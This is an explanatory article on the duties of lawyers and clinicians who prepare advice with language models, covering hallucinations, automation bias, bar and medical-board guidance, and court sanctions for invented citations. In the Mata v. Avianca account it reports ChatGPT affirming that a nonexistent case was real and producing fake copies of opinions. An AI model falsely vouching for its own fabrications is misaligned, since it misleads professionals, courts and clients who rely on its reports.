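# Professional Responsibility for Legal and Medical Advice Prepared with Language Models

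## What does it mean for a professional to be "in the loop"?

Professional responsibility is the set of duties that lawyers, doctors and other licensed practitioners owe to the people they advise. Courts and licensing bodies enforce these duties. In the past few years, many practitioners have begun to prepare advice with large language models, which are programs that generate text in reply to a question or an instruction. Most rules on this practice require a licensed person to interpret what the program produces and make the final decision. The usual name for this is a "human in the loop", which means that a person must review or approve a system's output before it takes effect.

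Governments license law and medicine because clients and patients usually cannot judge the advice they receive. A tenant who loses her home after bad advice may never learn that the advice was bad. Licensing keeps out people without the required training and lets a public body revoke the licences of those who fall short. Courts measure a practitioner's work against the standard of care, the level of skill and care the law expects of a reasonable professional in the same position. A language model has no licence, so the rules apply to the person who uses it.

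That person is now typical of both professions. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of responding physicians had at least one AI application in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. The survey's headline figure of 81% also includes the 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. In a survey of more than 700 lawyers for Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026), 83% said they used AI at work. Both surveys rely on self-reporting and count light use along with heavy use. Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) gives a better idea of regular use, reporting that 47% of law-firm attorneys use AI three or more times a week, up from 27% a year earlier.

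### Why the errors are fluent

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its developer, the company that builds or sells the model or a product made from it, trains it on a very large body of text. During training, an algorithm adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, to bring the model's predictions closer to the text. The finished model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of the words so far, adds one, and repeats this until the answer is complete. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a second stage of training, in which developers reward outputs that people prefer and penalise those they do not. Products for professionals often add a search function so that the model can draw on case law or a patient's chart while it writes.

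A hallucination is fluent model output that is false or invented, such as a citation to a court case that does not exist. A language model produces real and invented citations by the same procedure and in the same even prose. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with a database, which returns nothing when it holds no matching record. A language model generally returns something, and although it may hedge or decline, its tone is not a reliable sign of whether evidence supports the answer.

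*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to two causes, one of which is statistical. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn from many examples, but a birthday, much like a rarely cited tenancy decision, is an arbitrary fact that a model can learn only if it appears often enough in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training. When the researchers asked one model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

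The other cause is how models are graded. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Any guess with some chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining, so a developer who tunes a model to do well on these tests also tunes it to guess. Hallucination rates have fallen from one release to the next, and *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty. Reviewers therefore see fewer false statements than they did a few years ago, but the wording still doesn't show which statements are false.

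People tend to accept a machine's suggestions without adequate independent checking. Experimenters documented this tendency, called automation bias, in aviation in the 1990s. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) says it is most dangerous when the person is short of time, the task is mentally demanding and the system seems authoritative. All three conditions can easily occur in a busy clinic or law office. Refusing every suggestion would prevent the bias but also lose the benefit of using a model, so the proper aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting a model's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

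### Five steps from question to advice

Advice prepared with a model passes through five steps. Someone or something gathers the facts, the model produces an output, someone interprets it, someone decides what to advise, and someone tells the client or patient. Two invented cases show how differently these steps can go wrong.

Suppose a tenant asks a law firm whether she has to leave after her landlord gives her thirty days' notice. An assistant on the firm's website collects the lease, the date of the notice and the landlord's reasons. A model then drafts a memo for the firm stating that the notice is too short and she can stay. The memo cites a named appeal decision as settling the point, but the decision does not exist. A lawyer has to interpret the memo by finding out whether the decision is real, whether the notice rule covers this kind of tenancy and what the memo leaves out. Deciding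 what to advise is a separate step, because even if the notice is defective, the tenant might do better to bargain for time and moving costs than to fight. The lawyer then writes to her with the advice.

Suppose a patient sends a message through a clinic's online portal. He started a blood-pressure tablet two weeks ago, feels dizzy when he stands up, and asks whether he should stop taking it. The system collects his medication list and recent readings from his chart, and a model drafts a reply saying that dizziness is common in the first weeks and that he should stand up slowly and keep taking the tablet. This is sound general information. But the patient has been vomiting for two days, which he did not mention and nobody asked about, and a dehydrated patient on some of these drugs may need to pause them and have a blood test. The clinician has to interpret the draft in light of this patient's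 condition, decide whether he should keep taking the tablet, and send the reply or telephone him.

The lawyer's error arose when the model produced its output, and a search outside the memo will expose it. The clinician can't find the other error by rereading the draft, only by asking the patient another question, because it arose earlier, when the system gathered the facts.

In both cases the reviewing professional, a licensed lawyer or clinician, is responsible for interpreting the model's output and deciding what advice to give. The tenant still chooses whether to stay, and the patient still chooses whether to take the tablet. The developer's choices shaped the draft, and the deploying organisation, the firm or clinic that put the system into use, decides how long a review may take.

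A person could, however, stand at any of the five steps. A paralegal could interview the tenant, or a nurse could word the reply to the patient, while software did everything in between. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, define the human in the loop broadly, as anyone "involved in a single, particular decision made in conjunction with an algorithm". Their examples include a doctor who chooses whether to consult a diagnostic tool and a lawyer who resets the search terms in software that sorts documents for a lawsuit. The definition does not require the person to be effective, so someone who approves every draft unread still counts. Crootof and her coauthors chose it deliberately, because the law so often puts people into automated processes without making sure they can do anything useful there. The narrower sense, review or approval before the output takes effect,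 is the one that matters for professional advice.

Even the narrower sense doesn't settle how the professional and the model should divide the work. *Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026) reviewed 113 papers on decisions made with language models and found 17 recurring ways of dividing the roles. It also tested different divisions on real diagnostic cases and found that the choice could change both the model's output and the resulting decision. Written rules seldom specify roles in such detail. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that the literature on accountability often invokes human oversight without stating who reviews, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule.

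Related terms describe how closely a professional is involved in each case. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) uses "on the loop" for a human who supervises a system and steps in only when necessary. Autonomous advice reaches the client or patient without a professional reviewing the case first. Asynchronous oversight falls between these two. For example, a chatbot might question the dizzy patient at midnight, and a clinician would review the exchange in the morning before the clinic released any advice. The clinician would want the dialogue history, which is the full record of prompts, answers and corrections that led to the output, to see whether the chatbot had asked about vomiting.

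The patient's case is already common. In the American Medical Association survey, 19% of physicians used AI to draft replies to portal messages, up from 9% in 2024. The Law Gazette reported a survey in Britain and Ireland by Clio, a legal software company, in which 89% of legal professionals used AI tools but only 7% of clients recalled their lawyer disclosing it. Some clients may have forgotten being told, and Clio has a commercial interest in the subject, but the gap is too wide for these factors to explain all of it.

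### The jobs a human may have

Legislators continue to require a human in the loop. According to Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* (2026), Washington State passed a law this year that requires a physician to review certain algorithmic decisions. Crootof and colleagues complain that lawmakers rarely explain what they want the person to do. They list nine possible jobs, without claiming that the list is complete, and one person often holds several at once. The examples here come from the tenant's and the patient's cases.

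| Job | What the person is there to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch errors, fit a general answer to the individual, counter bias | The lawyer discovers that the appeal decision does not exist |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | A nurse answers messages by hand during a breakdown |
| Justificatory | Give reasons that the affected person can accept or contest | The lawyer explains why the notice is defective |
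| Dignitary | Treat the affected person as more than a data record | The patient hears from someone who has considered his situation |
| Accountability | Answer for the result, or take the blame for it | The lawyer signs the letter |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risks of automation | The clinic's policy names a reviewer, whatever the reviewer does |
| Friction | Slow the process down | No reply leaves the clinic until a clinician opens it |
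| "Warm body" | Preserve a human job | The firm keeps a lawyer on routine letters to protect the post |
| Interface | Connect the system with the people who use it | A nurse turns "woozy" into a clinical term |

An arrangement that suits one job may be useless for another because the jobs require different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who gives reasons must understand how the result came about but need not be able to change it. Someone who absorbs liability may only have to be present. A partner who signs forty letters an hour can put a name on the tenant's letter but will not find the invented case. A research clerk with a good database would find it but cannot answer to the licensing body for the advice. The jobs can also conflict, since each hour of useful friction at the clinic makes the dizzy patient wait an hour longer.

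Some stated reasons for keeping a human in the loop conceal other motives. Crootof and colleagues suspect that professionals who want to protect their jobs tend to argue that they are needed to correct errors, and they find it predictable that the American Medical Association prefers the phrase "augmented intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". The suspicion is reasonable, but a doctor with an interest in staying in the loop may still catch mistakes.

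One of Crootof and colleagues' own examples suggests that human reviewers do catch some errors. Michigan used an automated system to accuse people of unemployment-benefit fraud, at first without any human involvement. An audit found that 93% of those fully automated accusations were wrong, and that 44% were still wrong when a human reviewer took part. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the reviewers may not account for the whole drop. Crootof and colleagues describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they assume that combining humans and machines yields the strengths of both and no new weaknesses.

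### Control, accountability and liability

A professional can be in control of advice, accountable for it or liable for it, and any of these can be true without the others.

Control is the power to affect what happens. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets two conditions for it. The system's behaviour must respond to the human's reasons, and it must be traceable to a human who understood it and could influence it. A clinician who rewrites the draft about the tablet meets both conditions. A clinician who sends it unread does not meet the second, because the reply carries a name but can't be traced to anyone who understood it.

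Accountability is a relation between a person and a forum, such as a court, a licensing board or a client, to which that person must explain and justify what happened. Liability is the legal burden of paying compensation or bearing a penalty. Chaturvedi and colleagues object to treating the two as interchangeable, and call liability without accountability "punishment without proof". In practice, the two often fall on different parties. A hospital may pay damages for a mistake that its doctor has to explain to a board, while the developer, who had most control over how the model behaves, may owe the patient no explanation.

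Crootof and colleagues say that blaming the person in the loop may be legitimate if that person has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. For cases where these are missing, they borrow two terms from earlier work by M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang. A "liability sponge" is a person who takes the legal and moral blame for something they could not affect. A "moral crumple zone" is a person who takes that blame in a way that shields the system and the people who designed, sold or bought it, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the driver. American regulators found sixteen crashes in which Tesla's driving software had handed control back less than a second before impact, leaving the driver formally in charge but with no time to act.

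Software makers who call a product an "assistive tool" are saying that it informs a professional's judgement without replacing it. On that description, the lawyer or clinician keeps both the authority to decide and the responsibility for the decision. The law can reach a similar result through a non-delegable duty, whose holder stays answerable even when someone or something else does the work. Such a duty makes the lawyer answerable for the memo about the tenant's notice, but the firm has to give the lawyer time to look up the appeal decision.

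## What must a lawyer check, and what happens when the checking fails?

Two authorities can punish an American lawyer who relies on a model's mistake. The highest court of each state controls the licence to practise, usually through a disciplinary board or the state bar, and can suspend or revoke it. A judge can also impose a punishment, called a sanction, for misconduct in a particular case, most often a fine. Both authorities mostly apply duties that lawyers already owed when the research came from a junior colleague, rather than new law about language models.

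### Five duties

The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes model rules of conduct, which the states adopt with changes. In July 2024, its ethics committee explained in Formal Opinion 512 how those rules apply to generative AI. The opinion is advisory, but state bodies have tended to reach similar conclusions, as the Texas bar's ethics committee did in Opinion 705 (2025).

Competence means the knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation that a piece of work reasonably needs. The committee expected lawyers to know what a particular tool can and cannot do, without having to become experts in AI. It also expected them to verify the output, to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. Collecting ideas for an argument may need little verification. For summaries of a large batch of contracts, the committee accepted that a lawyer could compare a sample with the originals and, if the sample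 was accurate, rely on the tool for the rest. It was stricter about professional judgement, and said that a lawyer may not leave a tool alone to advise clients or negotiate their claims.

For the memo about the tenant's thirty days' notice, competence means finding the appeal decision in a court's or legal publisher's database and reading both the decision and the notice statute. A research product with a search function reduces the risk of an invented case but doesn't remove it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that measured hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such products. The products have improved since those tests, but the library also cites a 2026 federal appeal decision, *United States v. Farris*, as an example of the problem.

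The duty of confidentiality forbids a lawyer from revealing information about a client's case without the client's informed consent. Typing the tenant's lease and rent arrears into a chatbot may reveal them if the developer trains later models on its users' conversations, because the details could surface in answers to other people. The committee required lawyers to get consent before entering any client information into such a tool, and said a boilerplate sentence in the engagement letter is not enough. The lawyer also has to read the terms of use, or consult someone who has. Whether an opponent could later obtain the conversation is a separate question of legal privilege.

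Lawyers must answer truthfully if a client asks whether they used a model, and they must raise the subject themselves when the output, such as a prediction of how a lawsuit will end, will influence a significant decision. If the tenant's lawyer advised her to bargain based on a model's estimate of her chances, the lawyer should tell her. The committee did not ask lawyers to disclose every use of a model, so the duty to communicate may be looser than many clients expect.

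Unlike the other duties, candour to the court depends on what the lawyer knows. The ABA's rule forbids knowingly making a false statement of law to a court, or leaving an earlier one uncorrected. A lawyer who unwittingly cites an invented case may be incompetent but has not lied. If the other side then points out that nobody can find the case, silence or evasion is a separate breach. The committee told lawyers to review citations and analysis before filing, checking for false or missing authorities and misleading arguments.

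These duties also apply to supervisors who never used the tool. Partners and managers must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the firm's lawyers and other staff follow the rules. The committee took this to mean setting a clear policy on permitted uses and training people to apply it. In 2012 the ABA changed the heading of the rule on non-lawyers from "nonlawyer assistants" to "nonlawyer assistance", which made it easier to apply the rule to outside services and software.

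Some courts have since added explicit checking rules. The UNC Law Library quotes a 2026 change to one southern state's court rules that requires filings to include verification that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The change adds little to the duty of competence, but it makes it harder for a lawyer to claim ignorance.

### What a signature certifies

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure is American federal judges' most familiar means of enforcing these duties. At least one lawyer must sign every pleading and written motion, or the party must sign if they have no lawyer. By presenting the paper to the court, that person certifies, among other things, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing the law, neither of which an invented case can support.

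The signer vouches for the contents of the paper and for having formed a belief about them after an inquiry that was reasonable in the circumstances. A colleague can do the research but cannot form that belief for the signer. The US Supreme Court held in *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989) that a signer cannot leave the matter to a trusted subordinate or a partner, because by signing they assure the court that they have applied their own judgement. The Court was considering delegation to people, but its reasoning applies more strongly to software, which holds no licence that could be revoked and cannot appear before a judge to explain its work.

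A lawyer who reads a real decision and misjudges it in good faith has complied with Rule 11, which does not require the signer to be right. The rule also limits any sanction to what will deter repetition, which partly explains why the fines in these cases are small. Since 1993, firms have shared responsibility for their lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional.

An opponent who wants sanctions must first give the signer 21 days to withdraw the filing. When a judge acts without a request from the opponent, the signer gets no such chance, so the federal appeals court in New York requires proof of bad faith. Bad faith became the central question in the first famous case involving ChatGPT.

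### The cases from 2023 to 2026

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a personal injury. The lawyer who researched Mata's reply to the airline's motion to dismiss used ChatGPT because he had only limited access to federal case law. He was not admitted to the federal court in Manhattan, so a colleague at his firm signed the brief, without reading the cases in it. At least six of them did not exist. When the first lawyer asked ChatGPT whether one was real, it answered yes. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions by the French legal researcher Damien Charlotin, records that the lawyers at first stood by the cases and submitted purported copies, which ChatGPT had also written.

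In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 jointly, and to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool. He based his finding of bad faith on "acts of conscious avoidance and false and misleading statements to the Court" after others had raised the problem. If the lawyers had admitted the mistake at once, a judge acting on his own initiative might have found it hard to sanction them.

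Two years later the English courts heard a case in which nobody proved that AI had been used. Frederick Ayinde had asked the London Borough of Haringey for temporary housing while it reviewed its decision that he was not in priority need. A pupil barrister, or trainee, drafted and signed his claim for judicial review. The High Court's *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025) recounts that the claim cited five cases that did not exist, one of them under the reference number of a real decision about a charity's business rates. The claim also stated that the law required the council to house Ayinde during the review, although the statute says only that it "may" do so. A program that looks up case names would have caught the five fake cases but not the misreading of the statute.

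The council's solicitor searched for the cases and asked for copies. The barrister drafted a reply that described the problem as "cosmetic errors". A supervising solicitor at the law centre that had instructed the barrister approved the reply, and a paralegal sent it. The solicitor's only edit was to change "me" and "I" to "we". A judge ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each and referred the matter to their regulators. The law centre had never routinely checked the authorities that barristers cited to it.

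The barrister denied using AI for her research, and later suggested that she might have read AI summaries in search results without recognising them. The senior judges who then heard the matter thought she had either cited fake cases deliberately or used AI and untruthfully denied it. Either would be contempt of court, which requires more than carelessness. They decided against bringing proceedings, partly because the disputed facts would be hard to settle in a summary hearing. They cleared the paralegal, who had passed everything to her supervisor and followed his instructions.

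The judges also ruled more generally that lawyers who use AI for research must check it against authoritative sources before using it in their work, which expressly includes advice to clients. The same duty applies when lawyers rely on someone else's AI research, just as it would if they relied on a trainee's work. In a companion case, *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, a solicitor relied on legal research that his client had done with AI tools. Hausfeld's *Fake it ‘til you… get referred to the SRA* is named after the consequence, a referral to the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales.

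*Johnson v. Dunn*, decided in Alabama in July 2025, addressed whether promptly admitting the error is a defence. A large firm was defending the former head of the state's prison system against a prisoner's lawsuit. One of its partners used ChatGPT to add citations to two motions that a colleague had drafted, without checking them. The head of the practice group, whose name was also on the motions, did not check them either. All three apologised when the other side exposed the false citations. Judge Anna Manasco used the court's inherent power over the lawyers who appear before it, because Rule 11 does not cover motions about the exchange of evidence before trial.

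The judge publicly reprimanded all three lawyers, removed them from the case, referred them to the state bar, and made them send her order to their other clients and to the judges and opposing lawyers in their other cases. She reasoned that if fines and embarrassment deterred lawyers, there would be fewer earlier cases to cite. She did not sanction the firm, which already had a policy on AI and had responded thoroughly. She did not excuse the practice group leader for relying on a capable colleague.

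Courts handed down many more such decisions in 2026. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that one judge fined a lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course, but still granted part of his motion. In January a New York judge, Linda Kevins, explained that invented cases waste the opponent's and the court's time and money, and may harm the judges whose names appear on them. A Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in a lawyer's filings, fined him and referred him to the state bar, according to Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*. A federal judge in Massachusetts removed a California lawyer from an insurance dispute over three filings with false citations and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of his opponents' costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.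 In Ontario, a lawyer who had used invented citations had to pay $31,150 in costs to the Law Society, which licenses the province's lawyers. An expert quoted in Law Times's *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) said that no Canadian court or tribunal had ordered a higher amount.

Several of these lawyers failed to read the cases even after someone had caught their errors. Masnick (2026), in *ai hallucinations*, describes lawyers for an American campaign group whose corrected brief contained more fake cases. Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his filing did not appear in the real decisions he had cited. He removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate description of the cases in place. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. The court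 ordered him to pay $2,500 personally and did not sanction the firm.

In both the Alabama case and Brinsa's example, the firm's policy protected the firm but not the lawyer. This is a defensible reading of the duty to supervise, which requires only reasonable efforts. It also means that a firm can write a good policy, give its lawyers too little time to follow it, and leave the individual lawyer to face the penalty.

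A Delaware ruling shows how a court may treat a lawyer who had little time to review a brief. A federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had breached the rules of professional conduct over a brief containing AI-invented authorities. One was local counsel, the locally admitted lawyer whom out-of-state lawyers usually need in order to file there. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, he said he had received the brief at the last minute, but he took responsibility for its errors. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only the other two. His lack of time and his candour seem to have reduced the penalty, but they did not excuse the breach. A lawyer who cannot check a brief before the deadline should therefore ask for more time or refuse to put their name to it.

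The Ohio Supreme Court imposed the harshest penalty, unanimously suspending a Cleveland lawyer indefinitely on 24 November 2026. She had filed a brief drafted with AI in a lawsuit against the city. The city reported that four of the cases it cited did not exist. When the federal judge told her to produce them or explain, she sent 1,395 pages of other case law. At a hearing, she offered three different cases with similar names before admitting under questioning that she had used AI and could not find the cases she had cited. The brief had also misrepresented seven real cases. The federal judge ordered her to pay $7,500 but did not hold her client in contempt.

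The suspension was for more than the four invented citations. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that the complaint covered five client matters, including a roofing dispute in which her former clients had won a $625,000 malpractice judgment against her. She had arranged to pay the $7,500 at $250 a month but had paid nothing by her disciplinary hearing. The court cited her dishonesty about the invented cases, along with neglect and incompetence in other matters.

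Across these decisions, what lawyers did after their errors were discovered usually mattered more than their failure to check. Castel said so explicitly, and much of the Ohio case concerned months of evasion. The Alabama case is the main exception. Nobody there kept defending the errors, but the judge still removed the lawyers from the case because she no longer thought small penalties worked.

### What the count of cases leaves out

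Charlotin's database held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Charlotin counts decisions in which a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that a party relied on material a model had invented. He also includes some in which the use of AI was alleged but never confirmed, which he describes as a judgement call. He excludes mere accusations and fake citations that have nothing to do with AI. The count cannot be used to rank countries because he has better access to American court records than to those of most other countries.

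Most of the cases in the collection involve people representing themselves, as Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. A smaller British collection has a similar make-up. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) provisionally placed 64 of his 100 entries with people who had no lawyer, including lawyers acting for themselves. Another 18 involved lawyers or law firms, and the rest were mixed or unclear. Lee also includes suspected and disputed incidents. People without lawyers have no licence to protect and often no access to a legal database, so most of the entries in both collections are weak evidence of how well professionals check.

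The number of new cases per quarter has fallen. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth when Robert interviewed him. The last figure will rise because the quarter was unfinished and courts take time to publish decisions. New cases fell by about 19% between the first and third quarters, while lawyers were using AI more. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools. He thinks the number of cases is modest, "all things considered", and he is probably right about invented citations.

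That explanation makes it harder to credit sanctions for the decline. The number of cases would also have fallen if lawyers had begun to check because they feared punishment, and the database doesn't show which caused the decline. In 2025, while cases were still multiplying, Judge Manasco observed that penalties were not deterring anyone. After that, penalties became heavier and the software improved.

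A more serious difficulty is that no one knows how often lawyers catch these errors before filing, because a lawyer who deletes an invented case from a draft leaves no public record. In *Mata*, *Ayinde*, *Johnson* and the Ohio case, the opposing side looked for the citations and could not find them. These cases show that the courts can catch an error after the responsible lawyer has missed it, since an opponent who is paid to find fault also reads the filing, and then a judge does.

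Most legal advice has no second reader of that kind. Suppose the tenant's lawyer accepts the memo and writes to her that she can stay. The landlord's solicitor never sees the letter. The mistake will surface only if she goes to court and loses, and perhaps only if another lawyer then asks why, which might lead to a malpractice claim. Now suppose the model had erred the other way and the lawyer told her that the notice was valid. She would leave, and nobody would learn that she had a defence. The lawyer's duty to check, which the English judges described, applies to both letters as it does to a court filing, but errors in the letters are far less likely to be detected.

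The cases also over-represent errors that are easy to prove. A judge can establish in minutes that a decision does not exist, but showing that a lawyer has misdescribed a real one takes longer and leaves room for argument. Charlotin's entry for *Mata* lists ten instances of fabricated case law and seven of misrepresented case law, though the case is remembered mainly for the fabrications. Hicks, who writes for the non-profit Free Law Project, describes errors ranging from fake cases to "arguments that quietly hurt the client". As models invent fewer citations, a larger share of the remaining errors will be of the quieter kind, so the number of cases could fall without any improvement in private advice.

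Sanctions are good evidence that someone answers for an error after a court finds it, but weak evidence that the duty to check makes lawyers do so. Some of the most heavily punished lawyers had ample warning, and a few had written or supervised the policies they broke. A better test would be to give lawyers drafts with known errors and count how many they find.

### Handing over the work and staying in charge

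Even a conscientious lawyer cannot repeat every step that a model or an assistant performs, because delegating would then be pointless. English judges recently had to decide how much work a lawyer may delegate, in a dispute that involved a person rather than a program.

A law firm hired a second firm to claim unpaid fees from two former clients, Julia Mazur and Jerome Stuart. A litigation executive at the second firm, who held no practising certificate, signed the claim form. The Legal Services Act 2007 makes it an offence for an unauthorised person to "conduct litigation". The High Court held in September 2025 that an unauthorised employee could assist a solicitor who was conducting litigation but could not conduct it, even under the solicitor's supervision. Local Government Lawyer reports that the ruling "sent shockwaves through the legal profession", because firms routinely gave such work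 to paralegals and trainees. The professional body for legal executives appealed.

In *Julia Mazur and another -v- Charles Russell Speechlys LLP, and others* (2026), the Court of Appeal reversed the decision on 31 March 2026. An unauthorised person may perform any of the tasks involved in conducting litigation, on behalf of an authorised person who retains responsibility, and the law then treats the authorised person as the one conducting the case. Crowther, Williams and Brain (2026), in *Mazur decision*, quote the court's requirement that this responsibility be more than formal. The authorised person must properly manage, supervise and control the work. For some work the solicitor must approve each step beforehand, while for routine matters regular meetings and checking samples of the work may be enough. Lady Justice Andrews put the test as whether the unauthorised person is "in truth acting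 on behalf of the authorised individual".

The judges left the details to the regulators, and the SRA published updated guidance on effective supervision on 12 June 2026 (gexall, 2026, on the blog *Civil Litigation Brief*). Bristol Law Society's *Mazur* warns that poor supervision can still be a crime under the Act, and that firms need evidence that their supervision is real.

*Mazur* is about people, and the Act does not specify when software stops being a solicitor's tool and starts to conduct the case. In the *Law Gazette*, Akber Datoo, a Law Society council member who runs a legal technology company, imagines a system that drafts the claim, picks the next procedural step and triggers the filing, while a solicitor gives it nominal review. The solicitor would be formally responsible for decisions that the system had in substance made. Datoo compares such a lawyer to a fuse, which does not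 direct the current and exists to fail when the system is under strain. This role resembles the "liability sponge" that Crootof and colleagues describe. Datoo proposes giving the reviewer enough understanding, authority and time to challenge the output.

The court's tolerance of sampling is the hardest part to carry over from a paralegal to a model. Suppose a model drafts a firm's routine letters and one in fifty, at random, contains a serious error. A solicitor who reads ten of them has about an 18% chance of seeing a bad letter (1 − 0.98¹⁰), and would need to read about 150 to have a 95% chance. The same calculation applies to sampling a paralegal's work, but a supervisor learns more from each sample. A paralegal who misunderstands notice periods will probably get them wrong repeatedly, and can explain the reasoning when asked. A model may handle forty notice periods correctly and invent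 an authority for the next, and its explanation may not reveal the cause because that is generated text too.

Sampling can still show that a tool is too unreliable for a task, and the ABA committee's contract example depends on it. But a lawyer cannot use sampling to establish that a particular letter is sound. The signer of a court filing has to read each case it cites, however well the tool has performed before.

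In one respect, English law restricts legal advice less than it restricts litigation. Lester Aldridge's *court of appeal clarifies supervised delegation in the conduct of litigation* lists tasks that the judges thought unlikely to count as conducting litigation, including work before a claim begins, letters to opponents, and legal advice about the proceedings. The offence under the Act that caused the alarm over *Mazur* therefore covers issuing the tenant's claim form but does not stop an unqualified person from advising her whether to bring a claim. A solicitor who lets a model draft that advice still owes the duties of competence and supervision.

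## What must a clinician check, and which rules require it?

Most medical advice resembles the lawyer's letter to the tenant more than a court filing, because no opponent reads it looking for mistakes. State medical boards license and discipline doctors, much as state courts do lawyers. The federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also regulates some of the software that doctors use, while no American agency reviews legal research products before they go on sale.

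### Reasons for following the model or departing from it

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) is the association of the 70 boards that license American doctors. In April 2024 its delegates adopted *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*, which applies existing duties to new tools, as the American Bar Association's opinion did three months later. It holds that "the physician is ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and should answer for any harm. It also recommends that boards scrutinize a doctor's use of a tool more closely as the tool's work comes closer to the practice of medicine, so a model that suggests a diagnosis calls for more scrutiny than one that books appointments.

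Doctors must know enough about a tool's design, training data and outputs to judge whether it is reliable. A doctor who follows its recommendation should be ready to explain why, and merely carrying it out may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. A doctor who departs from the recommendation should record the reason, which should generally be that following it would have fallen below that standard.

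So a clinician who sends the draft reply to the dizzy patient must be able to explain why he should keep taking his blood-pressure tablet. The model's suggestion is not reason enough, and a clinician looking for a better one will probably want to know whether he has been eating and drinking normally. If she telephones him, learns about the vomiting and pauses the tablet, she should record why she rejected the draft. The bar association's opinion has no equivalent for lawyers who discard a model's memo. The record gives a board something to examine later, but the FSMB's rule makes slightly more work for a doctor who disagrees with the software than for one who agrees, which gives a busy doctor a small incentive to agree.

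The FSMB accepts that doctors may use tools whose workings are too complex for anyone to follow. Doctors need not explain each step such a tool took to reach its recommendation, but they should offer a reasonable interpretation of how it got there and say why following or ignoring the recommendation met the standard of care. A doctor using a language model can usually justify the decision, which depends on the patient's condition, far better than they can interpret how the model reached its recommendation.

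Doctors must review any records that AI creates, such as notes generated from a recorded consultation. Poor record-keeping was already the basis for 6% of boards' disciplinary actions from 2015 to 2019. The FSMB also wants doctors to obtain consent before using an AI tool in a patient's care, and to tell patients when and how they use one. This duty of disclosure is broader than the one the bar association set for lawyers.

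Payne (2024), in *Medical Board Group Keeps AI Liability Focus On Doctors*, reports two objections. Glenn Cohen, who teaches health law at Harvard, was surprised that the FSMB put so much emphasis on physicians. He suggested that hospitals should bear some liability if they buy or introduce AI badly. He also pointed to developers, but acknowledged that suing them is difficult. Jesse Ehrenfeld, then president of the American Medical Association (AMA), complained that the FSMB would make the physician "solely liable". He wanted to hold responsible whoever is best placed to reduce the harm.

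The FSMB's report does not use the word "solely", and it recommends that hospitals train doctors, show them how each tool performs and review the tools regularly. But medical boards license doctors, so they can enforce only the recommendations for doctors. Cohen's criticism is therefore persuasive, because a board can discipline a doctor even though the doctor cannot judge the training data of a product that the hospital chose and the developer never documented. Courts separately decide who pays compensation for malpractice.

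State boards may adopt, change or ignore the FSMB's recommendations. In *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (2026), the FSMB asked a new group to draft recommendations or model guidelines, with particular emphasis on AI that performs clinical functions with little or no direct physician supervision. The 2024 report offers little guidance on such AI because it assumes that a doctor chooses to use a tool and then decides what to do with the result. The AMA defended that assumption in June 2026, when it adopted policies stating that AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker.

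### The clinician in the definition of a device

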